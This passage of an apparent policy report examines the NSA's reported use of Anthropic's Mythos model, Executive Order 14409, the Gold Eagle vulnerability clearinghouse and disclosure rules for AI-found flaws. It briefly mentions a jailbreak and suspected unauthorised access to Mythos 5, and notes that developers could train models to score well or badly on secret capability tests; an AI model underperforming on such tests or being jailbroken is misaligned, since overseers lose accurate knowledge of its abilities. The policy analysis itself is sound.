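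Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* adds that the engineers were helping to customise the model for "specialized applications". The sources did not know whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the tool and showed staff how to use it. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because an engineer who adapts the model to examine one brand of router has helped with every later break-in that uses the result, even without knowing about it.

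Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement when WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) came out on 6 June. The report gives the number of engineers and their task, and its account fits the NSA's known mission, but it depends on two people whose names and motives the public doesn't know. The engineers' presence is likely, but their part in any actual operation is unknown.

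### Senator Warner and the classified systems

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of Warner's remarks. Warner was arguing that the country could not rely on companies to test their models voluntarily, and he said "thank God it was Anthropic" that had this one.

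Ten days later the remark was circulating online as proof that an AI had breached the NSA. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, had quoted the remark. He said on 21 June that social media posts had removed essential context, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. A US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd. The work was, by this account, red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses.

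An unnamed official then gave the Associated Press a similar account, which SecurityWeek published as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on the tests through Project Glasswing. Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

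Warner was repeating a private conversation, and the official had an obvious reason to make the result sound less alarming. Still, both agree that the model found weaknesses in classified systems within hours. They disagree about whether it broke into them and, by implication, how many systems it affected. Virtual Uncle suggests that the testers used replicas of the real networks but offers no evidence, and the official quoted by the Associated Press did not say so.

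This is also the best-supported case of the NSA or its partners using Mythos defensively. It may have led to equities decisions, if the model found flaws in commercial products and not only mistakes in how the networks were set up. It isn't clear from the accounts which it found.

### CISA's later access

CISA, which defends civilian networks and has no hacking mission, got the model later. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April, citing two sources, that the agency did not have it, although CAISI was reportedly testing it and the Treasury was negotiating for access. Anthropic had already briefed CISA on the model. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, which may have limited its ability to act, but Axios could not establish whether that explained the delay.

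Civilian departments also had little guidance. Defense One (2026) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director was supposed to lead on the matter, but in its absence Anthropic briefed departments' chief information officers in early May. On 11 June officials were still discussing whether CISA should use Mythos to scan other agencies' networks. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) quotes a White House official who called the agency's access "imminent".

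CISA had full access to Mythos Preview by the middle of the month, according to a US official and a second unnamed person in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The official said that access had arrived about a week earlier and that the White House had not yet set clear parameters for using the model. CISA did not comment. The NSA had therefore had the model for at least seven weeks before CISA did. There is no public evidence that anyone planned this order, and the NSA has more people able to use such a tool. But for those weeks the NSA, which might keep a flaw secret, could search for flaws with Mythos while CISA could not.

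### The NSA loses Mythos 5

By June Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5, only to vetted users, and a more limited version, Fable 5, widely. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those working inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody within hours, according to a letter from five senators in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

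The senators wrote that the government had cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). Officials may also have acted because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relays this claim from a Semafor report based on one unnamed person.

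On 19 June, a week after the shutdown, the NSA told some of its analysts that they would lose the model, according to one of two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The other said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The official who spoke to Joshi said the agency's red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing.

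The result was odd because the NSA employs only US citizens and the order was aimed at foreigners. The agency lost a tool because of how a private company had to comply with another department's rule. The loss may have interrupted defensive work in particular, if the red teams lost access while other parts of the agency kept an older version.

The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. The NSA could then legally get the model back, but it is not publicly clear whether or when it did. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the most specialised of three tiers in its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals its strongest models with fewer automatic blocks on cyber work. Anthropic has not said publicly whether the NSA is in that tier.

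### Defensive purpose, offensive use

Anthropic wrote that Glasswing's partners would use the model to "find and fix vulnerabilities" in their own foundational systems, and that the other organisations could scan open-source software too. Red-teaming classified networks fits that purpose well. The NSA's search of Microsoft's products fits only if the agency meant to report what it found, because the NSA cannot repair Microsoft's code itself. Helping the agency break into Chinese or Iranian networks does not fit that purpose.

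That doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its own rules, because the offensive work may have come under a separate agreement. Defense One's source mentioned "prior arrangements" that could outlast the loss of Mythos 5, and the red teams got access through Glasswing, so the NSA may have had the model on two sets of terms. Nobody has published either set. Anthropic's announcement also said that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, which is consistent with supplying a spy agency, though the announcement doesn't mention doing so.

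A Glasswing partner could still reasonably feel misled. Microsoft joined a programme for securing its software. Within two months, newspapers reported that the NSA had used the same model to look for flaws in that software and that Anthropic's engineers were helping the agency with offensive work. There are no reports that the engineers passed on anything the partners had found, but a company deciding how much to tell Anthropic about its unpatched flaws would want to know what separates the staff who work with partners from those who help the NSA.

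### Should a developer supply the agency?

Supporters of supplying the NSA can point out that rivals will soon have similar tools. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards. The reported rationale for the offensive work was that America's adversaries would surely use such models, so an early advantage was essential. Leah Siskind, a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Defense One that China would "weaponize" its models once they were as good as Mythos.

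The expectation that rivals will catch up justifies offensive use mainly against equipment that Americans don't own. If the NSA finds a flaw in Windows or a router, a Chinese model may find the same flaw six months later, so for products that both countries use, this expectation is a better argument for quick repair than for secrecy.

The defensive case is stronger. The NSA is responsible for classified networks, and the tests showed that the model could quickly find real weaknesses in them. Defense Daily's *Slotkin* reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, urged the Pentagon at an April hearing to use Mythos for this. If Anthropic had refused the agency any access, those weaknesses might have stayed in place until a foreign intelligence service found them with its own model.

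But a developer that accepts this argument does not have to help with attacks as well. Opponents can also say that offensive work uses up scarce computing capacity. In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* says the government had apparently sought to monopolise the model's abilities through the NSA. That goes beyond the evidence, since officials also had security worries, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations after working with the government. Still, while capacity was short, a hospital supplier or a router maker could not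 use the computing time spent on offensive work.

Theft is another risk. At least one unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos within weeks of its launch, and the NSA had lost EternalBlue and other tools to the Shadow Brokers a decade earlier. A stolen version of the model adapted for attacks could do more damage than a single stolen exploit, because the thief could use it to find new flaws after makers patched the old ones. A thief might have trouble running it, though, if the model stayed on well-guarded servers.

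Both sides may overstate how much depends on this one model. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders who asked the government to lift its June order wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted defenders to have the models back, so they had some reason to play down the danger. If they were right, the NSA could do much of the same work with another company's model, and if Anthropic refused, the agency would lose time more than capability.

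### What other developers supplied

Much less is public about what other companies gave to dual-mission agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for work on AI in national security. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with the other three companies after its talks with Anthropic broke down in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI added some safety clauses to its deal after a public backlash, and the Pentagon accepted them.

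Such agreements make it easier for the NSA to obtain a model, since it is part of the Defense Department. They don't show that the NSA received one before general release or used one to look for flaws, because the same contract can cover drafting memos and translating documents. The closest evidence is Bloomberg's report that the NSA was comparing Mythos with other tools, but Curry, who summarized the report, doesn't say whether any of those was a rival company's AI model.

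Officials at the NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios. The NSA has said nothing as definite about its own access.

OpenAI also began to coordinate its releases with the government. According to the five senators, it limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration. President Trump had already signed an executive order that set out a voluntary procedure for showing such models to the government before release.

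## Executive Order 14409 and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, from June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defence. It directs agencies to harden their own systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. But section 3 also offers the government access to new models before almost anyone outside the company that built them, and section 2(d) creates a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, with a role for the NSA in both.

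### The NSA decides which models count

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well an AI model can carry out cyber work. They also had to set a threshold above which the NSA's director can designate a model a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but none of them has a veto.

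Publishing the tests would show foreign governments which kinds of attack worry the NSA, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. But while the tests are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold catches every strong model or only one or two. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage.

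Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it notable that an intelligence agency, the NSA, decides which models to designate, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA probably has the most relevant expertise in government, since its operators know what a skilled attacker needs. It is also likely to use the models it rates, and once it designates a model, the developer may hand that model over early.

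A developer can't opt out of the rating, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, and may never learn the result, because the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the label "isn't voluntary at all". But in practice the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without the developer's help. The order attaches no penalty to the label, and it bars reading section 3 as authorizing a licensing scheme.

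Handing over a model is voluntary. But ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to switch off its newest models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order. A developer that saw the shutdown might well hesitate to decline.

### The government goes first

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

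The order's 30 days of early government access end when the first outside companies get the model, which may be months before the public does. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. Under the order, companies like Microsoft, which had Mythos Preview from the start of Project Glasswing, would wait while the government had the model, even though a government agency breaks into their products.

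The government's role in choosing partners is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure, and officials know things about threats that a developer doesn't. But it could also create a conflict of interest. If the NSA had used the new model to find the missing length check in the imaginary router and wanted to keep the flaw secret, it would prefer that the router's maker not get the model soon. Nobody has reported the NSA shaping a list this way, and the developer and other departments also have a say, but the order doesn't prohibit it.

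### What "use" covers

The order attaches "appropriate" requirements to the government's access, covering the protection of secrets and intellectual property, security against hackers and insiders, and "use, and nondisclosure". The word "use" is the order's only limit on what agencies may do with a model during the window. It could mean that staff may only test the model, or just that they may not exploit the developer's trade secrets. Because the requirements need only be "appropriate", whoever writes the terms can choose between these meanings. One developer could insist on a ban on offensive work and a duty to report every flaw, while another could agree to terms with neither.

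The nondisclosure terms might delay a repair. They exist to protect the developer's unreleased model, but if they also covered the model's output, an NSA analyst who wanted to warn the router's maker might first need the developer's permission.

The order neither requires agencies to disclose the flaws they find during the 30-day window nor forbids them to keep those flaws secret, and it does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). It also preserves the authority that other laws give to agencies, which for the NSA includes collecting foreign intelligence. This doesn't show that the drafters wanted to give intelligence agencies a month to look for flaws to exploit. The stated policy is to harden government and private systems, and the drafters may have assumed that existing rules would cover any flaws found. But they did not specify what agencies should do during the 30 days,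 and the Congressional Research Service expects agencies to probe models for both offensive and defensive applications.

The NSA can also get models outside the window. On 5 June the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Strict terms of use during the window would therefore give little protection if the NSA could run the same model under a looser contract on day 31.

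### Thirty days with one model

If a developer has nearly finished a model, the NSA's director has designated it, and the developer agrees to the full 30 days, the router still has its flaw.

| Day | Event | Who can search with the model | Who knows of the router flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The NSA rates the model | The developer, and government testers if it lets them in | Nobody |
| 0 | Government access begins | The developer and government staff with access | Nobody |
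| 12 | An NSA analyst finds the missing length check | The same | The NSA |
| 20 | Officials and the developer agree on partners | The same | The NSA |
| 30 | Partners get the model | The developer, the government and the partners | The NSA, and any partner that finds the flaw |
| Later | Wider release, if there is one | Whoever the developer accepts | The NSA, and anyone else who finds the flaw |

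The order never requires anyone to tell the router's maker about the flaw. No partner can search with the same model from day 12 to day 30, which gives the NSA an 18-day lead. If the maker is a partner and takes a week to find the flaw and another 60 days to ship a patch, the flaw stays unpatched for 85 days after the analyst found it. If the maker is not a partner, it may stay unpatched much longer.

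This is close to the worst case for the maker. The developer's own staff can search throughout and are free to report what they find. The NSA could also decide on day 13 that the router is too important to leave unrepaired. The order leaves that decision to the agency, subject to any other rules that apply.

### The framework of August

A framework due by 1 August was supposed to provide the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying on 3 August that officials had finished it on time, but the White House would not describe its contents. The next day officials went through it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said that only participating companies would get the details. The White House had still not released the framework on 10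 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no public version appears to have followed.

Public information about the framework comes mostly from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source and combine state-of-the-art abilities with national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either the abilities or the risks. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would review the models. They asked companies for models as close to release as possible, so the government would search for vulnerabilities with nearly the same tool that partners would later get.

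The security measures address the worry about theft. If logs recorded each user's agency and questions, they could also help an auditor find out whether the NSA's hackers had used a model. The accounts mention only tracking who was using the model, and they don't describe any rule on flaws.

The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Officials told companies they might add these models later, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Sources could not tell Axios which trusted partners would get early access or whether allied governments could qualify.

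Critics of the secrecy came from different political directions. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules on AI, said a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only companies can read it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank wary of regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on the subject, wanted civilians in charge of overseeing these models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that the secrecy might also keep away companies that officials had not briefed, because they did not know what they would be joining.

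Which companies joined is harder to establish. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the August meetings, but that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists the same five and Microsoft as taking part in the process. Attending a briefing does not show that a company handed over a model, and nobody has published a signed agreement under the framework.

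Several companies were already sharing models under other arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By late June OpenAI and Google were submitting models for White House review and officials were pressing Meta to do the same, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. The largest American developers therefore probably give the government some access before release, but it is much less certain that they do so on the terms of section 3, or that the NSA is among the users each time.

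The framework is separate from the later "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a plan for independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These commitments concern how developers control their models and don't govern what an agency does with a flaw it finds.

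### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). By September, the law firm Wiley Rein described all three as managers of the clearinghouse in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not specified at launch which of the three would run daily operations or how they would protect sensitive data.

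Official accounts differ on how much Gold Eagle does. The order describes a body that coordinates searches, finds and validates flaws, and decides which patches matter most. A CISA fact sheet of 14 August, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), calls it "a software capability" for taking in AI-assisted reports, checking them and removing duplicates. The reports come in through VINCE, an existing coordinated disclosure platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the parent of CERT/CC.

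If a researcher finds the router flaw with an AI model and enters it in VINCE, software checks whether the flaw looks real, whether someone else has already reported it and how urgent it is. Paul Ruggiero of the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that ranked reports then go to CERT/CC "for potential coordinated vulnerability disclosure".

CERT/CC does not take every case. Its *General Policy Questions* lists several factors it considers, including whether a flaw affects many vendors, whether it could do damage across a country, and whether the person reporting it wants to stay anonymous. A flaw in one company's router might not qualify, but the same flaw in ten companies' routers probably would. If CERT/CC accepts a case, it coordinates disclosure with the vendors, but Gold Eagle can't force any of them to write a patch.

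A senior White House official told reporters that "a team of industry and government engineers" was ranking and fixing flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. These engineers may also see the report, and some of those in government probably learn of a flaw before a patch exists. The official also expected the hunt for flaws to use closed models such as Mythos, so Gold Eagle may find flaws itself as well as receive reports of them.

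The route for reporting flaws was due to change in the autumn. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that CISA would open a new platform on 17 September and that anyone reporting a flaw to CISA would have to use it after 17 November. CISA would manage its cases there directly, while people could still report to CERT/CC through the old portal. A researcher who cares which organisation holds her report would therefore have to choose the portal carefully.

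### Can the NSA see unpatched reports?

No public document settles whether the NSA can see the clearinghouse's reports. The order directs the Treasury to consult the NSA about forming the clearinghouse, but that doesn't give the agency access to the reports. The White House's launch statement (2026) names the Department of War as a participant and doesn't mention the NSA. Nothing published bars the NSA from seeing the reports either.

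At least some NSA staff can probably see reports of unpatched flaws. The NSA belongs to a department that helps manage Gold Eagle, and it employs many of that department's experts on software flaws. Its defenders also have a legitimate need for the reports, because a flaw in a commercial router could expose a classified network. Wiley Rein lists federal agencies among the recipients of validated flaws, but does not say whether they get the details before a patch exists. If the NSA's defenders do see such reports, the important question is whether they may share them with colleagues who hack.

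The clearest terms may come from an older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats. The senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle depends on it. The act covers information about software vulnerabilities and lets agencies including the Defense Department receive it. The government may use the information only for listed purposes, such as protecting systems, responding to threats to life and prosecuting certain crimes. Ordinary foreign intelligence gathering is not on the list, so it would be hard to justify using a flaw that a company reported under the act to read the foreign ministry's traffic. An agency might still argue that spying on foreign hackers counts as identifying a threat, which the act allows.

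That protection is uncertain. Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether taking part in Gold Eagle qualifies under the act, which was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. The protection also would not stop the NSA from using a flaw its analysts had found independently. Whether the VEP applies to flaws reported to the government is a separate question.

Gold Eagle's effort to prevent duplicate searches could give the NSA useful information even without the reports. Someone has to keep a list of who is examining what so that two teams don't examine the same router. An agency that saw this list would know which products nobody was checking, and a retained flaw would probably last longest in those. This is an inference from how such a system has to work, and there is no evidence that the NSA has used Gold Eagle this way.

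### Doubts about the clearinghouse

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, thinks the government should not have built Gold Eagle. "The private sector is doing a great job here," he told Cybersecurity Dive. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard had all started their own projects. Stamos also said that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws, and that the administration should restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, also asked why officials had not put more resources into existing bodies.

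The objection about CISA seems stronger than the one about the private sector. Companies can coordinate repairs, but they know less than the government does about what foreign spies are targeting and have fewer ways to reach a small water utility. Even Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard and so has a competing project, called telling people about a flaw and what to do about it "a really important role for the government". These points support a government programme, but they don't support putting it in the Treasury.

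Choosing the Treasury makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who had doubted that a formula could settle equities decisions, objected that researchers and software makers had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and had working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury had neither such relationships nor the mission. The government responds that CISA helps run Gold Eagle and that reports still go through the system researchers know. This answers much of her objection, at least if the Treasury lets CISA and CERT/CC handle the cases.

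Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary. According to GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, it will work only if companies trust it enough to hand over their findings. The NSA's unclear role gives companies a reason to hold back, and a published rule against passing reports to the agency's hackers would have little downside for the defenders. Lorenc expects most people to keep going to the software's maker first anyway. Moussouris said the clearinghouse can prevent duplicate searches only among "the people inside the tent". She thought coordinating the government's own scanning was a more realistic aim.

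Capacity is the most immediate problem. Moussouris said CERT/CC did not have the money for enough analysts to handle a programme of this size, and reports could wait for weeks or months. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Officials are relying on automation and on ignoring less important flaws. At a security conference in August, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization". Software can remove duplicates and rank reports, but people still have to get manufacturers to respond.

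A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract thieves. Moussouris asked why anyone would "hack [more than a thousand] open-source projects" if one break-in could yield the whole collection. The Congressional Research Service raises the same risk, and the NSA and the CIA had both lost secret collections of hacking tools within the previous decade. At launch, Gold Eagle was already taking reports, but the senior official said that administrators were still creating a way to distribute flaws without leaks. The risk would shrink if the clearinghouse passed reports on quickly and deleted the details, but no rule requiring this is public.

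The main argument for the scheme is speed. Attackers can now use AI to build an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Mandiant reported in March that exploits appeared an average of seven days before patches. Volunteers who maintain open-source software were already struggling to keep up with repairs. If 50 researchers report the same router error, one checked report with a suggested fix is far more useful to the maker than 50 emails. Moussouris agreed that filtering and routing reports would be "real value if it is executed well". She and Lorenc criticised the programme when it was one month old, and some of their complaints were about details the government had not yet explained.

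The government has released very little information for judging Gold Eagle's results. The White House said on launch day that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws, but it gave no count and did not name the companies involved. SC Media expected Anthropic to be one of them. No public total appears to have followed, so outsiders don't know how many flaws the clearinghouse has handled, how many its users have patched, or how long software makers waited to be told about them. In August, Moussouris warned officials that "nobody will ever know if this helped" unless they recorded a baseline at once.

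## Whether the US disclosure rules reach flaws found with AI

Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), so any duty to submit a flaw found with AI has to come from the 2017 charter. The charter has no rule about AI, but the basic case doesn't need one, because the test for submission would be the same whether an analyst found the imaginary router's missing length check by reading the code, running an ordinary scanner or asking a model.

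Whether the US disclosure rules cover a flaw depends on who found it and who else knows about it. An agency must submit a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, and Willcockson shows that the rules' reach depends heavily on how these terms are defined. "Newly discovered" refers to a zero-day that the US government discovers, or to new information it discovers about one. The 2010 policy also mentioned flaws found by contractors or reported by companies and foreign allies, but this definition doesn't.

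The opening of the White House charter leaves unclear whether the disclosure rules cover flaws found with AI. The process applies when the government "obtains knowledge of" a flaw, which would include a tip from outside. But the same paragraph also refers to vulnerabilities "discovered by the USG" (the US government), which might not include such a tip.

### Five routes to the same router flaw

| How the flaw reaches the government | Newly discovered by the government? | Exclusion that might apply | Must an agency submit it? |
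|---|---|---|---|
| An NSA analyst finds it with a model | Yes | Nondisclosure terms or a sensitive operation | Almost certainly |
| An AI developer's engineer finds it while working at the NSA | Yes, at the latest when NSA staff learn of it | Nondisclosure terms or a sensitive operation | Probably |
| The router's maker reports it before a patch exists | No, because the maker already knows | None needed | No |
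| A researcher reports it through Gold Eagle | Unclear | Possibly the one for prompt disclosure | Unclear until the maker knows, then no |
| GCHQ finds it with a model and passes it on | Unclear | Agreement with a foreign government | Probably not |

When a government analyst uses an AI model to find a flaw, the government has discovered that flaw, because the model is the analyst's tool. The NSA's best argument for keeping it from the board would probably come from its contract with the AI developer. Zetter describes an exemption for flaws bought under a nondisclosure agreement, but this shouldn't cover flaws the agency finds with a model it paid to use. If the contract treated the model's output as the developer's confidential information, however, a government lawyer could argue that the contract restricts disclosure. Outsiders can't rule this out because the contracts are not public and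 the annex on exemptions is classified.

The engineer's case is a little weaker. Nobody has published the legal status of the Anthropic engineers who reportedly worked inside the NSA. Willcockson suggests that the 2017 definition may cover only what federal employees discover. That reading seems too narrow, because the charter also applies to contractors. Even if the engineer is not a contractor, the government gains new information about a zero-day as soon as she shows an analyst what she found. The risk is that she might build the attack into a customised tool without reporting the flaw separately, and the NSA would then be using a flaw that nobody had written up for the board.

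If the router's maker finds the flaw with its own model and warns the NSA, the agency does not have to submit it for review. The charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor knows about it, which Willcockson finds consistent with the charter's purpose of deciding whether to tell the vendor. But the board can also limit how agencies use a flaw, and it cannot do that if the flaw is never submitted. The charter does not stop the NSA's hackers from using the flaw during the 60 days that the maker spends on a patch. The 2015 information-sharing law might forbid this if it covers the maker's report. The 2010 policy was arguably stricter on this point, because it treated a flaw as publicly known only when information about it was in the public domain.

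The definition also assumes a single vendor. Suppose the router's maker knows about the flaw, but a company that sells the same hardware to hospitals under a different name does not. An agency could treat the flaw as known and tell nobody. This matters more with AI because models have found many flaws in open-source code that companies build into their products.

A flaw reported through Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse, is the hardest case. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a tool for spotting duplicate reports and supporting validation. During that work, officials may know about a flaw that the maker doesn't. On the narrow reading, no agency has to submit the flaw, because a private researcher discovered it. The duty does apply on the broad reading, because the government has obtained knowledge of a zero-day.

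The broad reading seems better. The charter's main stated aim is to put the public's interest in cybersecurity first, and under the narrow reading an agency could avoid review by having outsiders search for flaws. But sending every report to the board would be pointless when the clearinghouse is about to tell the maker anyway. A sensible rule would require submission only when an agency wants to use the flaw or delay its disclosure. The published text contains no such rule, although its exemption for flaws that staff find through research and intend to disclose quickly comes close.

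Some software has no maker left to notify. At a July forum on AI held by the CVE Program (2026), which keeps the standard list of known flaws, Daniel Larson of CISA described AI tools finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who is responsible. If the government received a report of such a flaw and nobody published it, the flaw could remain a zero-day indefinitely.

AI developers may also tell the government about weaknesses directly. The security newsletter article *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in December 2026 that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in cryptography. Days earlier, the NSA had cited discoveries by unnamed AI companies when it told operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption designed to resist quantum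 computers. The companies withheld their methods and did not say which algorithms are affected.

The charter's rule on NSA-approved cryptography is hard to apply here. The companies located these weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. Mathematics has no vendor who could be unaware of the weaknesses or write a patch, so they don't fit the definition of a zero-day well. The NSA's warning is evidence that it acted as a defender, but it doesn't show how much detail the agency received or whether the Equities Review Board considered the matter.

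If GCHQ finds the router flaw with a model and shares it with the NSA, the US board will probably never review it, because flaws received under a memorandum of understanding are exempt. Without a memorandum, review again depends on whether receiving a flaw counts as discovering it. With AI, GCHQ could also tell the NSA only that the router's login page is worth a look, and an NSA analyst could have a model find the error that afternoon, which would rarely have happened in 2017. The NSA would then have discovered the flaw itself and should submit it, but it might claim that anything it learned from the tip falls under the memorandum.

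As described, the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would not resolve these questions, because it concerns whether the process can handle weaknesses in AI systems, not flaws that AI models find in other products, such as ordinary routers.

### What a review of single flaws misses

The charter assumes that an agency finds a flaw, keeps it for a while and uses it more than once. A capable model makes keeping and reusing a flaw less necessary. Athena, a system from the security company Chainguard, validated over a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour run with Mythos, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Most of the flaws let an attacker run commands on a machine without logging in.

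An agency with an AI tool that produces exploits on demand could have one two days after choosing a target and finish the operation before the board's next meeting. It would still have to submit the flaw, but a yearly review of retained flaws achieves little if the agency can discard each one after a few days and find another. The charter covers flaws and not the means of finding them, so the board never considers whether the agency should have such a tool.

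A model working on its own could also break into a router without anyone learning which flaw it used. The NSA could then say it did not know the method, as the FBI did in the San Bernardino case, although this excuse would be weaker if it kept logs of what the model did.

Under the charter, a flaw must be exploitable to count as a zero-day, but a model may report hundreds of suspicious passages of code before anyone tests them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026) noted that when an official described the weaknesses Mythos had found, it was unclear whether attackers could have exploited them immediately. An agency with 500 unconfirmed findings could test the 20 that look useful for operations and leave the rest in a queue, with no duty to tell anyone about them.

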